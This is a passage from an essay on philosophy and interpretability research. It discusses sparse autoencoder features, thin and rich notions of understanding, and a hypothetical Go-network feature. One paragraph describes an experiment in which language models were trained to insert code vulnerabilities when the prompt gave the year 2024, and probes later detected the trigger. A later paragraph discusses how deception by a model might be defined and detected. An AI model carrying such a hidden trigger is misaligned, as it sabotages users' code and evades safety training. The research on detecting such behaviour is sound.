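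Philosophers may also show that a supposed problem rests on a doubtful assumption. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how researchers set it up. One setting might produce a single feature for living groups in Go, and another might produce separate features for living groups in the corners, on the sides and in the centre. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling one level the real one, and that the best way to divide a network may also depend on the purpose. Some divisions will still be better than others because they predict the effects of interventions more accurately.

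Interpretability researchers might object that they can do this thinking themselves. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, for instance, exposed a weakness in probes without needing a theory of representation. Williams and colleagues agree that scientists can contribute, but say that philosophers know relevant distinctions that scientists would otherwise have to reinvent, and have more time for broad questions because they don't have to build the experiments. The examples of belief and introspection support this reply by showing that philosophers have helped, though they don't show that researchers would have missed the same problems without them. Williams and colleagues also accept that many philosophers don't yet know enough about interpretability, and that arguments made without looking at experiments are unlikely to help.

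### No claim, a thin claim or a rich claim

Some researchers could do their work without claiming that a network understands anything. One approach, which the survey calls "pragmatic interpretability", aims to monitor or change a model's behaviour without first explaining it completely. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The survey reports that linear probes could later detect from the activations whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

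The researchers in that experiment knew what they had hidden and could label examples of it. Without such labels, it is harder to say what a probe has found, and a plausible name can be misleading. The survey warns that a feature may have a clear human interpretation and still play no causal part in what the model does. It may also stop tracking the concept on unfamiliar inputs without any sign that it has failed.

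Most claims about concepts in AlphaZero, Othello-GPT and KataGo need something like a thin, functional notion of understanding, because they are claims about what a network's states represent and how the network uses them. This notion requires a state to carry information about something, to affect behaviour because of that information and to be capable of error. It doesn't require the system to explain itself or to be conscious. The evidence can come in degrees, as Herrmann and Levinstein say of beliefs in language models.

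Research on deception may need a richer notion of understanding. On the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. A false sentence can also be a joke, part of a story or a mistake. To tell a lie from a mistake by looking inside a model, a researcher therefore has to find something that works like a belief and conflicts with what the model wrote. To show that the model meant to mislead, the researcher also has to find something like an intention.

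Some philosophers call a model deceptive if its outputs predictably mislead people, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions. This definition may be enough for deciding whether to release a product. But Williams and colleagues point out that it covers only behaviour and its effects, whereas researchers who hope to detect deception from internal states assume that those states help determine whether a model is deceptive. A definition that requires beliefs and intentions needn't require consciousness, since researchers could look for states that play those roles. It is still controversial whether current models have any.

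### A feature called "living group"

Which of these notions researchers adopt affects what they can infer from an ordinary result. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests a feature in a Go network on 1,000 groups of familiar shapes. The feature is active for 490 of the 500 living groups and 10 of the 500 dead ones, so it matches the group's status 98 per cent of the time. Intervening on the feature changes the network's moves. The researcher names it "living group", then tests it on 100 doomed ring-shaped groups. It is active for 95 of them.

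An average score could easily hide this failure. If one in every 1,000 groups in the original test had been a doomed ring, the feature's accuracy would have fallen only from 98 to 97.9 per cent.

| Notion of understanding | What the name "living group" claims | What the rings show | What the name allows one to infer about an untested shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The feature predicts life in the shapes tested | It doesn't predict life in rings | Nothing until someone tests it |
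| Thin | The network uses the feature to represent life | The network makes an error, or the name is slightly wrong | If the feature is active, the network will tend to treat the group as alive, rightly or wrongly |
| Rich | The network grasps why groups live | It lacks this grasp or fails to use it | It should judge the group correctly if the same reason applies |

The rings rule out the rich inference unless the researcher can show that something else in the network kept it from using what it understood. A researcher who makes no claim about understanding can record both results accurately but has little basis for guessing where the feature will fail next.

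The thin notion suggests an experiment to distinguish whether the feature represents life but makes a special error with rings, or represents groups that usually survive in self-play. In the second case, it should also be wrong about other doomed groups that are rarely tested in self-play, even if they contain no ring. The researcher could compare its performance on such groups with its performance on ordinary dead groups of the same size. If the feature failed only on rings, "living group" would be a reasonable name with a known exception. If it failed on most of the unusual groups, a label such as "living_M" would be safer, and training the network on more rings probably wouldn't fix its other mistakes.
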